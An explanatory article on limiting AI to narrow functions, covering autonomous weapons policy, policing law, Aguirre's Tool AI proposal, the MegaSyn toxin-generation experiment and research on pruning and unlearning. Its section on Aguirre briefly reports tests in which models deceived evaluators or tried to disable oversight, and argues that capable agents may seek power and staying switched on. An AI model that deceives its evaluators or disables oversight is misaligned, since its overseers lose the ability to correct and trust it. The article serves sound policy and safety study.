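# Restricting AI to narrow functions, and what is different about military, policing and security uses

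## What it means to limit an AI system, and what changes when its task is force

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people usually need judgement for, such as recognising an object in a picture, translating a letter or planning a route. One idea for keeping these systems ethical is to restrict them, either by building a system that can do only one job or by forbidding a versatile system certain jobs. Much of the argument about this idea concerns weapons, policing and guarding places such as schools, where the job is to use force on people or to protect them from it. The debate continues, and Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the US president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

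A narrow AI system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or reading licence plates. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. How many tasks a system can do doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, has a very narrow task: it finds enemy radar emitters and destroys them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, classes the Harpy as arguably an autonomous weapon.

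### Function and purpose

A system's function is what it does, and its purpose is what people use that function for. For example, software connected to a camera above a concert hall entrance might detect human outlines and report a count every few seconds. If the hall may hold 400 people, the staff close the doors at 400 for fire safety. The same camera could hang over a square during a protest and send the count to a police commander, who uses it to decide whether to bring in more officers or close a street. The software is the same and its error rate is about the same, but a different person reads the count and uses it to make different decisions.

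An engineer can check a limit on function by taking the system apart. If a camera reports only the number of people at a protest and stores no images, nobody can use it to find out who came. Inspecting the camera won't reveal its purpose, though. That requires finding out who sees the count, what they decided and what records they kept. Limiting a system's function rules out some purposes but seldom leaves just one, and the system or its data can later be used for purposes other than the one that justified it (function creep). Laws, licences, contracts and policies therefore sometimes include use restrictions, which are rules that forbid certain uses of a system even though it could perform them.

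### Where a limit can sit

The people counter can serve again to show the places where someone might put a limit.

| Where the limit sits | Example | Who can lift it | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of what to build | The maker leaves out face recognition | The maker, or anyone able to add the missing part | Inspection or testing of the product |
| Training and configuration | The maker sets up a general vision model to return only counts | Whoever controls the settings or can retrain the model | Test requests for forbidden outputs; logs |
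| Law | A statute bans crowd counting at protests | The legislature; sometimes a court | Regulators, lawsuits, complaints, the press |
| The operator's policy | A police chief forbids use at protests | That chief or a successor | Internal audit; outsiders need published rules and logs |
| A contract | The seller's terms exclude protests | Both parties together; the buyer can also change supplier | Audit or monitoring rights, if the contract grants them |

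One product often has several of these limits at once, and it can be hard to tell which of them is restraining it. Anduril, an American weapons company, makes the Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. According to Just Security, the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive indicated in a 2023 interview that an operator still decides whether to attack. System design and standard operating procedure together keep the drone from doing everything it could. Any part of that restraint that depends on procedure could disappear without a change to the drone itself.

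The best documented operator's policy in this field is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, since rebranded the Department of War) issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon that falls under the directive before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive that review for "urgent military need", so the department can suspend its own policy. Congress requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements do not oblige the secretary to ask Congress's permission. The presidential memorandum of 2026 gave the Pentagon 90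 days to review and update the directive; the descriptions here are of the 2023 text.

Contractual limits on AI depend heavily on someone being able to check that the supplier is following them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that took effect in September 2026 and lets the department's programmers use only AI services whose suppliers guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or train outside models on it. The suppliers must also let designated authorities audit and monitor use, since otherwise the Pentagon would mostly have to take their word that they were keeping that guarantee.

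Law is usually slower to change, and some rules make no exception for emergencies. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which concern policing, allow no departure even during political instability or a public emergency. The principles are soft law, which guides states but does not bind them as a treaty would. Even so, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations* that human rights bodies have used them widely to judge whether a particular use of force was arbitrary.

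### How much a person still does

Discussions of military AI classify systems by the human's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. The Congressional Research Service matches the terms to the Pentagon's categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected, as with a guided missile that steers itself to a chosen target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can pick and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon picks and attacks targets without supervision.

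The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The rest of the definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a supervisor with a stop button does not take a weapon out of the category. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change means less than it might seem to.

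US policy does not require a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does. The phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary on the 2012 directive from the think tank CSIS. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term. Many states and campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control", but its meaning is also disputed.

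Some cases also don't fit clearly into one category. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, since a person selected the group but the group no longer exists.

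A decision-support system makes recommendations, and a person formally decides. It might rank buildings by the likelihood that they hold weapons and pass the list to an officer, who approves or rejects each one. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to software that only advises, even if the advice determines who dies. The person's control may be only formal, because they can approve a recommendation with very little checking (automation bias).

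The balance between human and AI control may also be shifting. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a human initiates them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with the doctrine's vision, since the official was describing current systems rather than future ones.

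### Trust, reliance and accountability

Philosophers tend to use the word "trust" more strictly than people do when they ask whether they can trust a machine. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. One can rely on somebody's habits, fear or greed, but trust is reliance on their good will. Immanuel Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier observes that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. She describes trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Later writers often shorten her test to the claim that only trust can end in betrayal, but *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that she wrote "betrayed, or at least let down", which is much milder.

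The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports two objections to Baier's account: we trust strangers without presuming any good will on their part, and a swindler relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some philosophers drop the distinction between trust and reliance and treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low. On that view, a well-tested machine would seem to qualify. On Baier's view, a soldier relies on a targeting program but trusts, if anyone, the people who built it, tested it and ordered its use.

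Baier describes trust as a relation with three parts, in which one person trusts another with some particular thing, so going beyond what was entrusted is itself a breach. Her example is a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. However kindly he meant it, he has acted in an untrustworthy way. A fire-safety office that handed its head counts to the police could be criticized for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, past some threshold, the more you monitor and constrain people, the less you are trusting them. Audits and logs let the public rely on an institution that it has no particular reason to trust.

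Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, while causal responsibility means having brought the harm about. Often one party causes the harm and another is accountable for it. MeriTalk reports that under the Pentagon's software guidance, developers remain fully accountable for code that an AI tool wrote. Police law has had a similar rule for decades. Under the United Nations principles, senior officers who neither fired a shot nor gave an order must still answer for unlawful force by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of it and did not do all they could to prevent, stop or report it. A machine can cause a death but cannot answer for it, and some philosophers argue that in certain cases no person can fairly answer for it either, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

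### What sets force and protection apart

A patient can refuse a diagnostic program and a shopper can close a chatbot, but someone in front of a police camera or under an armed drone has not agreed to its use. Force is, by nature, used on people whether or not they consent. Its results also cannot be undone. A mistaken shot may kill someone, whereas a bad film recommendation wastes an evening. The ICRC warns that even milder weapons may kill, such as a plastic bullet fired at close range or riot-control gas used in an enclosed space.

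Force is usually used under the authority of the state. Soldiers and police have powers that other people lack, and a citizen who dislikes how they use an AI system cannot switch to a competitor. This matters more because the records are often closed. The American targeting doctrine is unclassified, but the newest version the public can read dates from 2018, according to NDTV.

Unlike the people counter at the concert hall, military and police systems face people who try to fool them. An enemy or a criminal will hide, use decoys or attack the software, so good results on a test range may not last. The Congressional Research Service notes that Pentagon policy requires testers to try weapons against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures, and to test again if the system's way of operating changes, for instance through machine learning.

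All of these conditions occur together unusually often in weapons and policing, but each also occurs elsewhere. Surgeons make irreversible mistakes, for example, and spammers adapt to filters.

### The rules on force in war and in policing

Two bodies of international law govern the use of force against people, and they start from different assumptions. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013), a report on an expert meeting convened by the ICRC, compares them.

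The law of armed conflict assumes that armies will attack each other. Under its first rule, distinction, a party may direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. The law presumes that force against a lawful target is necessary. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This test does not count the target's own life. Attackers must also take constant care to spare civilians.

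Policing falls mainly under human rights law, which was originally meant to protect individuals from their own state. Police must justify each use of force. They must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Proportionality differs from the test of the same name in the law of war because it weighs the suspect's life as well as the lives of bystanders. The duty of precaution also differs, since police must plan to avoid using force at all, while an army must plan to avoid harming civilians.

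The experts considered the case of an enemy fighter who is alone and asleep. He is a lawful target under the rules of war, but the rules of policing require officers to arrest him if they can, because he threatens nobody at that moment. Software that told fighters from civilians without error would make the distinction that the rules of war require. It would be of little help to a police officer, who has to know whether this person endangers a life now and whether anything short of force would work.

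It is not always obvious whether the rules for fighting or for policing apply. Soldiers run checkpoints and face riots, and Gaggioli records that the line between fighting and policing inside an armed conflict is not entirely clear in international law. The choice also affects what must happen after force is used. Under the policing rules, the state must investigate at least whenever someone alleges a violation of the right to life. Under the United Nations principles, officers must also promptly report any injury or death they cause, and the people affected, or their dependants if they have died, must have access to an independent process, including a court.

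## The proposal to build narrow tools instead of general AI

The earliest chance to limit an AI system comes when its developers decide what to build. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments intervene then, by stopping companies from building AI that outperforms experts at almost any intellectual task and works without supervision. Companies would build controllable tools instead, many of them narrow. Anthony Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology.

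### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Several AI companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), often explained as "human-level" AI. Aguirre finds that phrase too vague, because people differ widely in ability and software is already far better than us at arithmetic but worse at other things. He uses three properties instead. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world with little human oversight. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, including tasks its developers never trained it for. Intelligence is competence, which Aguirre counts as strong when a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

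Many systems have one or two of these properties. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins at expert level but does nothing else. GPT-4, the 2023 model behind ChatGPT, could attempt almost any task involving text, but Aguirre rates it weak in both autonomy and intelligence. He counts MuZero, a program that learns to play many games, as both general and intelligent. So far only humans have had all three properties, and he thinks a system that combined them could replace people wholesale.

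If a system has no autonomy, a person has to carry out its suggestions and can refuse. If it has no generality, its developers know what sort of thing it will do. A chess program, for example, will only play chess, even if some of its moves are baffling. If it isn't very intelligent, people can notice what it is doing and stop it. A system that is autonomous, general and highly intelligent has none of these safeguards. Aguirre adds that money, power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable agent might seek them even if its instructions are harmless. He also expects such a system to be good at AI research and to design better versions of itself, which could lead to AI far beyond any human ability (superintelligence).

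As evidence, he cites tests in which existing models deceived their evaluators or tried to disable oversight. The tests show that this behaviour can occur in some circumstances, but not that every capable agent would behave this way.

Aguirre calls the systems he would allow "Tool AI". The category includes narrow AI, but also general systems that only answer questions and general systems that are no more capable than people. A tool can still be dangerous, but he likens it to a chainsaw and the systems he would not allow to a pet tiger. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in his essay *Keep The Future Human*, requires people to make the important decisions. If a tool acts by itself, its developers must guarantee limits on what it can do. A guarantee here means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance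 that a person can always shut the program down. Engineers can prove such things only for short programs and simple properties, so Tool AI with proven limits depends on research that is far from complete.

Aguirre also admits that the three properties are hard to separate. Greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

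### Caps, liability and licences

Aguirre's firmest limits are on computation. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and they measure this work in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Aguirre would cap training at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about fifty times as much and more than any system had used when he wrote in March 2025. He would also limit how fast a system can run to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. A model like GPT-4 needs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought. OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, needed roughly 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second to solve abstract puzzles as fast as a person.

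Developers would have to report any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in training or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second in use, the latter being roughly the capacity of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The training total would include the computation used for earlier models that contributed to the final one. To close a loophole, a company that trains a small model on the outputs of a large one would also have to count the large model's computation.

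Computation is easier to regulate than software because it needs scarce hardware. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Chipmakers could also design chips to run only with regular permission from a regulator, or to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would stop anyone from assembling a large cluster in secret.

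The weakness of a cap on computation is that computation only roughly indicates capability, and capability only roughly indicates risk. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models followed the same trend, the cap would have to fall tenfold about every two and a half years to keep blocking the same abilities. A cap also doesn't restrict specialised models that need little computation. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and a dangerous model that used as little would also fall under the cap.

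The caps are a backstop, and Aguirre relies on liability law for the systems below them. Companies are usually liable for harm only if they were at fault. He would make developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful, as the owner of a tiger might have to. Liability would also be joint, so victims would not have to work out which of several companies did what. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

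A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the computation the caps allow. These exemptions would steer companies towards tools. Courts could apply strict liability fairly soon, while a licensing system would take longer to set up. Aguirre's version has five tiers and relies on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

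| Tier | Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case with guaranteed limits on risk, including a kill switch nobody can remove |
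| 4 | Above either computation cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

These tiers mostly sort systems by what they can do, whereas the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses. The tiers are therefore a poor guide to weapons. The Harpy drone, for example, is highly autonomous but has almost no generality, so it could never reach tier 3, regardless of how lethal it was. Aguirre does allow for exceptions based on use. In a footnote, he says that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

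### Earlier ideas of a tool

The proposal to build tools is older than the current models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a charity that hoped to make a future superintelligence safe by giving it the right goals. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this would probably fail because one mistake in the goals could be catastrophic and nobody could test them in advance. He suggested keeping AI in "tool mode", like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can take it or ignore it.

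In Karnofsky's terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action. He thought this would work even for an AI that was better than people at everything, so his tool could be completely general as long as it didn't act.

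Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed limiting the task instead. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many specialised systems together do everything people want from AGI. A service means performing a task for someone, such as translating a letter or recognising a face. When people need something new, other services interpret the request, suggest a design, and build and test the new service. The collection is general because it can keep adding services, so no single system has to be general.

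The services Drexler proposes can still use broad knowledge. A superb translation service might draw on chemistry, history and psychology, but only to translate a text, and its task would end there. Drexler also allows agents if they are stable products with bounded tasks. Developers could test such products thoroughly before release because they wouldn't rewrite themselves afterwards.

### Pressure to turn tools into agents

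The best-known objection is that people won't be content with tools. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that human approval slows a system down. If a person takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the overall speed. A competitor who removes the person avoids this limit. People can also make the results worse. Chess players working with computers once improved on the programs' choices, but from around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square. Gwern sees the same pressure to remove people in American drone warfare, where the air force has struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones and there are signs that the overseers are starting to approve decisions without really checking them.

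Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and when to look something up will learn more than one that passively receives data. An agent can also behave like a tool by answering questions and doing nothing else, so in principle it should never do worse. The short post *Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument.

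If an owner asks a planning program how best to use the owner's resources, the most valuable of those resources may be the program itself, and the best plan may be to let it act.

Some evidence supports the argument about intelligence. Aguirre reports that GPT-4o scored 56% on a test of PhD-level science questions, on which human experts average about 70%. The models o1 and o3, which developers trained to reason at length before answering, scored 78% and 88%, so choosing how to think evidently helps. But a model that thinks for ten minutes and then answers a physics question is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it doesn't affect the world until somebody uses the answer.

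The economic argument is harder to answer, and events so far favour Gwern. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI extinction risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that companies are deliberately making their models into agents because customers want them. Karnofsky replied in 2012 that if people will launch unsafe agents to gain power, the remedy is security measures that stop them. Aguirre's liability rules have a similar aim, since a company that removed the human to save money would take on a much larger legal risk. Gwern accepts that regulation can slow the change but expects the pressure to remain. Tool AI therefore needs enforcement, which is hardest to impose on armed forces that fear a rival will ignore the rules.

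### Harmless tasks that need dangerous abilities

A second group of critics doubts that giving an AI a harmless task makes the AI harmless. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports a suggestion from senior people in AI: build an extremely persuasive model and use it only to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI. The model would only talk, but to change the minds of wary politicians it would have to predict their reactions in detail and steer them towards a conclusion, and those abilities would work just as well on its own operators. The piece compares the plan to training an AI to drive red cars and hoping that it can't drive blue ones.

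They also suspect that making AI narrower makes it less useful. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in the 1990s but had little effect on the economy, whereas ChatGPT led people to expect great economic change because it could do so many things.

Drexler's example of a translator suggests one reply, which is that broad knowledge need not lead to broad action if developers optimise a system for a bounded task. Experiments would have to show whether they can train a model to do only one job. Aguirre could also reply that he isn't relying on a narrow AI to save the world, because in his plan governments prevent superintelligence and the tools only have to be useful. The website says that a worldwide ban on everything except, say, programs that prove theorems might work, but that the ban alone would be responsible for the success. Aguirre could accept that. The objection still applies to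 chatbots and other persuasive tools, which need a good understanding of people to do their ordinary job.

### Tools in human hands

People can use even an obedient tool for harm. Drexler warned that AI services could empower bad actors, and Keep The Future Human gives the example of chemical weapons. A rich criminal who wants them must now find chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. With a capable and loyal AI system, the criminal would no longer need to. Aguirre thinks better versions of current safeguards may be enough if companies control access, but people can usually strip the safeguards out of a model that anyone can download. He would therefore restrict what developers may publish.

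Max Tegmark, another physicist who advocates Tool AI, faced this objection in an online discussion. He replied that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so a system without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the safety standard and could not be sold. For tools that are controllable but dangerous, he gave the example of plastic explosives, which are already subject to laws on who may use them and how. His critics answered that most people understand a tool as something that doesn't act by itself, and that his definition made the proposal equivalent to "build AI safely".

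The definition rules out systems that escape control, but it doesn't address misuse, because a controllable system does what its controller wants. To address misuse, Tegmark needs the rules on explosives, which restrict how systems are used rather than what can be built.

### The drug-discovery experiment

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, showed that making an AI tool narrow does little to prevent misuse. Some of them worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used a model called MegaSyn to invent possible medicines. The software scored each molecule the model proposed, rewarding a predicted medical effect and penalising predicted toxicity. Before a Swiss conference on how new technology could affect chemical and biological weapons, the team wondered what would happen if they rewarded toxicity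 instead.

In less than six hours, on one of the company's servers, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents that were not in the training data and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The team did not synthesize any of them, so the results are only predictions, some of which may be wrong. Turning a computer design into a weapon would also take much more work.

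The researchers said they had hardly thought about misuse in their years of using AI to find drugs, and they called the result a wake-up call for their field. They recommended ethics training for scientists, a way to report concerns to the authorities, and controlled access to models instead of unrestricted release.

MegaSyn was narrow and acted only on instructions. In Aguirre's scheme it would probably fall in tier 1, far below any cap on computation, and qualify for ordinary liability. Its function hardly changed during the experiment, since it still proposed and scored molecules, but its purpose changed completely. Aguirre's footnote about virology would cover a case like this only if regulators knew which specialised models to look for.

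Work on safeguards since 2025 has concentrated on biology. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that further training could restore some of the missing ability, which is a problem for any model that people can download and modify. A survey by the research group Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind in only about 3% of 375 biology models.

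Other safeguards apply after a model has produced a design. Companies that make DNA to order compare requests with lists of dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that some screening software missed dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They worked with the software's makers on an update that caught about 97% of the designs most likely to function. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for federally funded institutions to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. These measures would not stop the misuse of a model like MegaSyn, because making its molecules doesn't involve ordering DNA.

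### What the proposal would cost

Aguirre thinks the world would lose surprisingly little by giving up AGI, since scientists could use powerful tools to speed up their own work. He accepts that some cures would come later and that this would be a real loss. But he argues that people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. This argument is more persuasive for humanity as a whole than for patients who would die before the delayed cures arrive.

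Giving up general AI for narrow tools looks like a bigger sacrifice in 2026 than it did when Aguirre wrote. He could cite narrow systems that beat everyone at Go, and he reported that o3, a general model, had solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of questions designed to challenge elite mathematicians. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a corrected version. The two scores come from different sets of problems, so they don't measure progress exactly. Still, research mathematics is among the most specialised kinds of work, and a general model has now solved nearly all the problems in one of its hardest tests.

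Aguirre's plan wouldn't necessarily forbid such a model. If it only answered questions, it would be general and intelligent but passive, and could go on sale in tier 2 after registration, audits and an approved safety case. However, he counts a system as autonomous if people can easily make it autonomous, and companies now build their leading models to work as agents. Many of these models would probably fall into tier 3, where the developer has to guarantee limits on risk, which nobody yet knows how to do. In practice, that could keep the models and their mathematical abilities off the market.

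He suggests a compromise in which a developer could use half of a permitted computing budget for general training and the other half for a small range of tasks, to get a system with superhuman skill in one field and near-human ability elsewhere. The general training matters because even a nominally narrow task, such as driving, can take a lot of knowledge about the world to do reliably. We can't tell from Astra's score how well a specialised system with the same budget would have done. If it would have done nearly as well, the main drawback of Aguirre's plan would be having to build a separate system for each field.

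## Experiments on making a model do one job only

The case for narrow tools would be stronger if developers could make a specialised model as good as a general one and be sure that it did nothing else. Researchers have tested whether each is possible. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that the best systems in any field are currently general ones. The best programming models, for example, also know about Roman history and home cooking. To make a model for one field, developers usually train a general model further. Max Tegmark also defended Tool AI in the online discussion.

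### Five ways to narrow a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

The obvious way to get a narrow model is to train it only on examples of the job. A developer can start with random weights (training from scratch) or continue training a general model on those examples (fine-tuning). A fine-tuned model may keep many of the general model's other abilities.

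Distillation uses a large existing network, the teacher, to train a small new one, the student. For each example of the job, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and the student learns to reproduce them. If a handwritten 4 is unclear, the teacher might assign 80% to 4 and 15% to 9. The student can learn more from those probabilities than from the correct answer alone.

Pruning cuts down a large network instead of training a new one. The developer switches off each neuron in turn, measures how much the error changes on the job the model is meant to do, and removes neurons starting with those that change it least. Further training on that job then restores the lost performance.

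In unlearning, the developer collects examples of what the model should forget, then tries to alter the model so that it does badly on them but as well as before on everything else.

The cheapest method is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A developer might instruct the model to book medical appointments and decline everything else. This doesn't change the model's weights, so even a company that rents the model and has no access to them can use this method.

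### Why some narrow skills need broad training

Michaud and colleagues invented a puzzle to find out when training only on the narrow job fails. The network receives a string of 68 ones and zeros. Four are control bits, or switches, and the other 64 are task bits. Each switch has its own fixed group of four task bits. When one switch is on, the network has to output whether that switch's group contains an odd or an even number of ones (the group's parity). When all four switches are on, it has to output the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups. The network has to learn from examples which bits belong to which switch.

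Parity is hard to learn because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. If the bits are random, a network that has identified 15 of the 16 relevant bits still can't do better than guessing.

The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four small puzzles and the large one. Within two billion examples, 27 of them had learned the large puzzle, most with fewer than 200 million. The researchers also trained 40 networks on the large puzzle alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. Practice at other tasks therefore helped much more than extra practice at the task itself.

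The likely reason is that the small puzzles offer a shortcut, since a network that can already solve them has to combine only four values instead of 16. For example, if the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, their parities are odd, even, odd and even. Two odd groups make an even total, which matches the 10 ones altogether. The answer is p<sub>1</sub> ⊕ p<sub>2</sub> ⊕ p<sub>3</sub> ⊕ p<sub>4</sub>, where each p is 1 for an odd group and 0 for an even one, and ⊕ means adding and keeping only whether the result is odd.

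Networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) also learned the large puzzle much faster than networks with one. This fits the explanation, since the first layer could solve the small puzzles and the second could combine the answers. But even networks with one hidden layer benefited from the mixture, so the shortcut can't be the only reason it helps.

If useful skills depend on each other in this way, a developer may have to train a general model first and then narrow it. The general model would still exist, and someone would have to control access to it. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't claim that most real tasks resemble it. They point out that developers can train self-driving cars without the huge collections of text that language models need.

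### Why it is hard to cut out a skill

If each skill in a general model had its own neurons, a developer could easily narrow the model by deleting the neurons for unwanted skills. To test this approach, the researchers trained networks on two families of parity puzzles, then tried to remove the ability to solve the hardest puzzle in one family while keeping the ability to solve the hardest in the other.

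Pruning alone quickly damaged the skill the researchers wanted to keep. Some further training on that skill restored it, but part of the unwanted skill had often survived the pruning. The result depended on the network's random starting weights. In some networks, the two skills were separate enough for pruning to remove one completely.

A change to the training made pruning work better. Before cutting anything, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted skill while adding a penalty to its error:

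total = error + λ × (size of neuron 1's weights + size of neuron 2's weights + …)

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the penalty's strength. This penalty favours reducing all of a neuron's weights to zero over shrinking every neuron a little, so the network relies on fewer neurons. The researchers could then prune more heavily, and could not bring back the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. That is encouraging, but the networks were tiny and had only a handful of skills.

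### Pruning compared with distillation and training from scratch

The team then tested the narrow job of recognising only even handwritten digits. Their general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and classified 98.7% of all digits correctly. They compared how many neurons and training examples each method needed to produce a narrow network that reached 97% accuracy on the even digits. Pruning did better than distillation or training from scratch. It could also reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods couldn't do consistently.

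For language models, the job was to predict the next piece of text in Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and then trained it further on Python. The pruned model predicted the code better than distilled models or models trained from scratch, when size and the amount of new training data were the same. The researchers describe this result as tentative because they hadn't searched for the best training settings. The comparison also leaves out Llama's original training, so it mainly applies to developers who already have a general model.

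After enough further training, models with random parts pruned did about as well as models with the parts that had the least apparent effect on Python pruned. The method had evidently not found a separate set of "Python neurons".

The researchers didn't test the pruned digit and language models on anything outside the narrow job. Their results show that pruning can produce a small model that is good at Python, but we don't know how much else it can still do, which is more important for safety.

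Michaud and colleagues also question whether narrow models can be as strong as general ones. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to extract the ones they want. But if its ability comes from one general method of reasoning, a narrow model may never be as strong.

### Removing a skill and hiding it

Unlearning tries to remove the unwanted skills directly. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main techniques. One runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the material to forget, but this tends to damage unrelated abilities too. Developers can also fine-tune the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about a topic, or push its internal activity on that topic towards random noise. According to a study the review cites, much of the noise technique's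 effect comes from disrupting the model whenever the topic comes up, and the knowledge itself may remain.

The review concludes that methods based on fine-tuning or simple adjustments "typically mask rather than eliminate capabilities". A model that has lost a skill will fail however someone asks, but a model whose skill is only hidden will also fail as long as whatever hides it keeps working. A single test score therefore can't show whether the skill is gone or hidden.

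Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, give a clear example of hiding a skill. They gave a model maths problems and recorded how active each neuron in certain layers was. They then used each neuron's average activity and usual spread to define a region of activity typical of maths. If a new question produces activity inside that region, their program stops the model from answering and prints "Your query is not valid."

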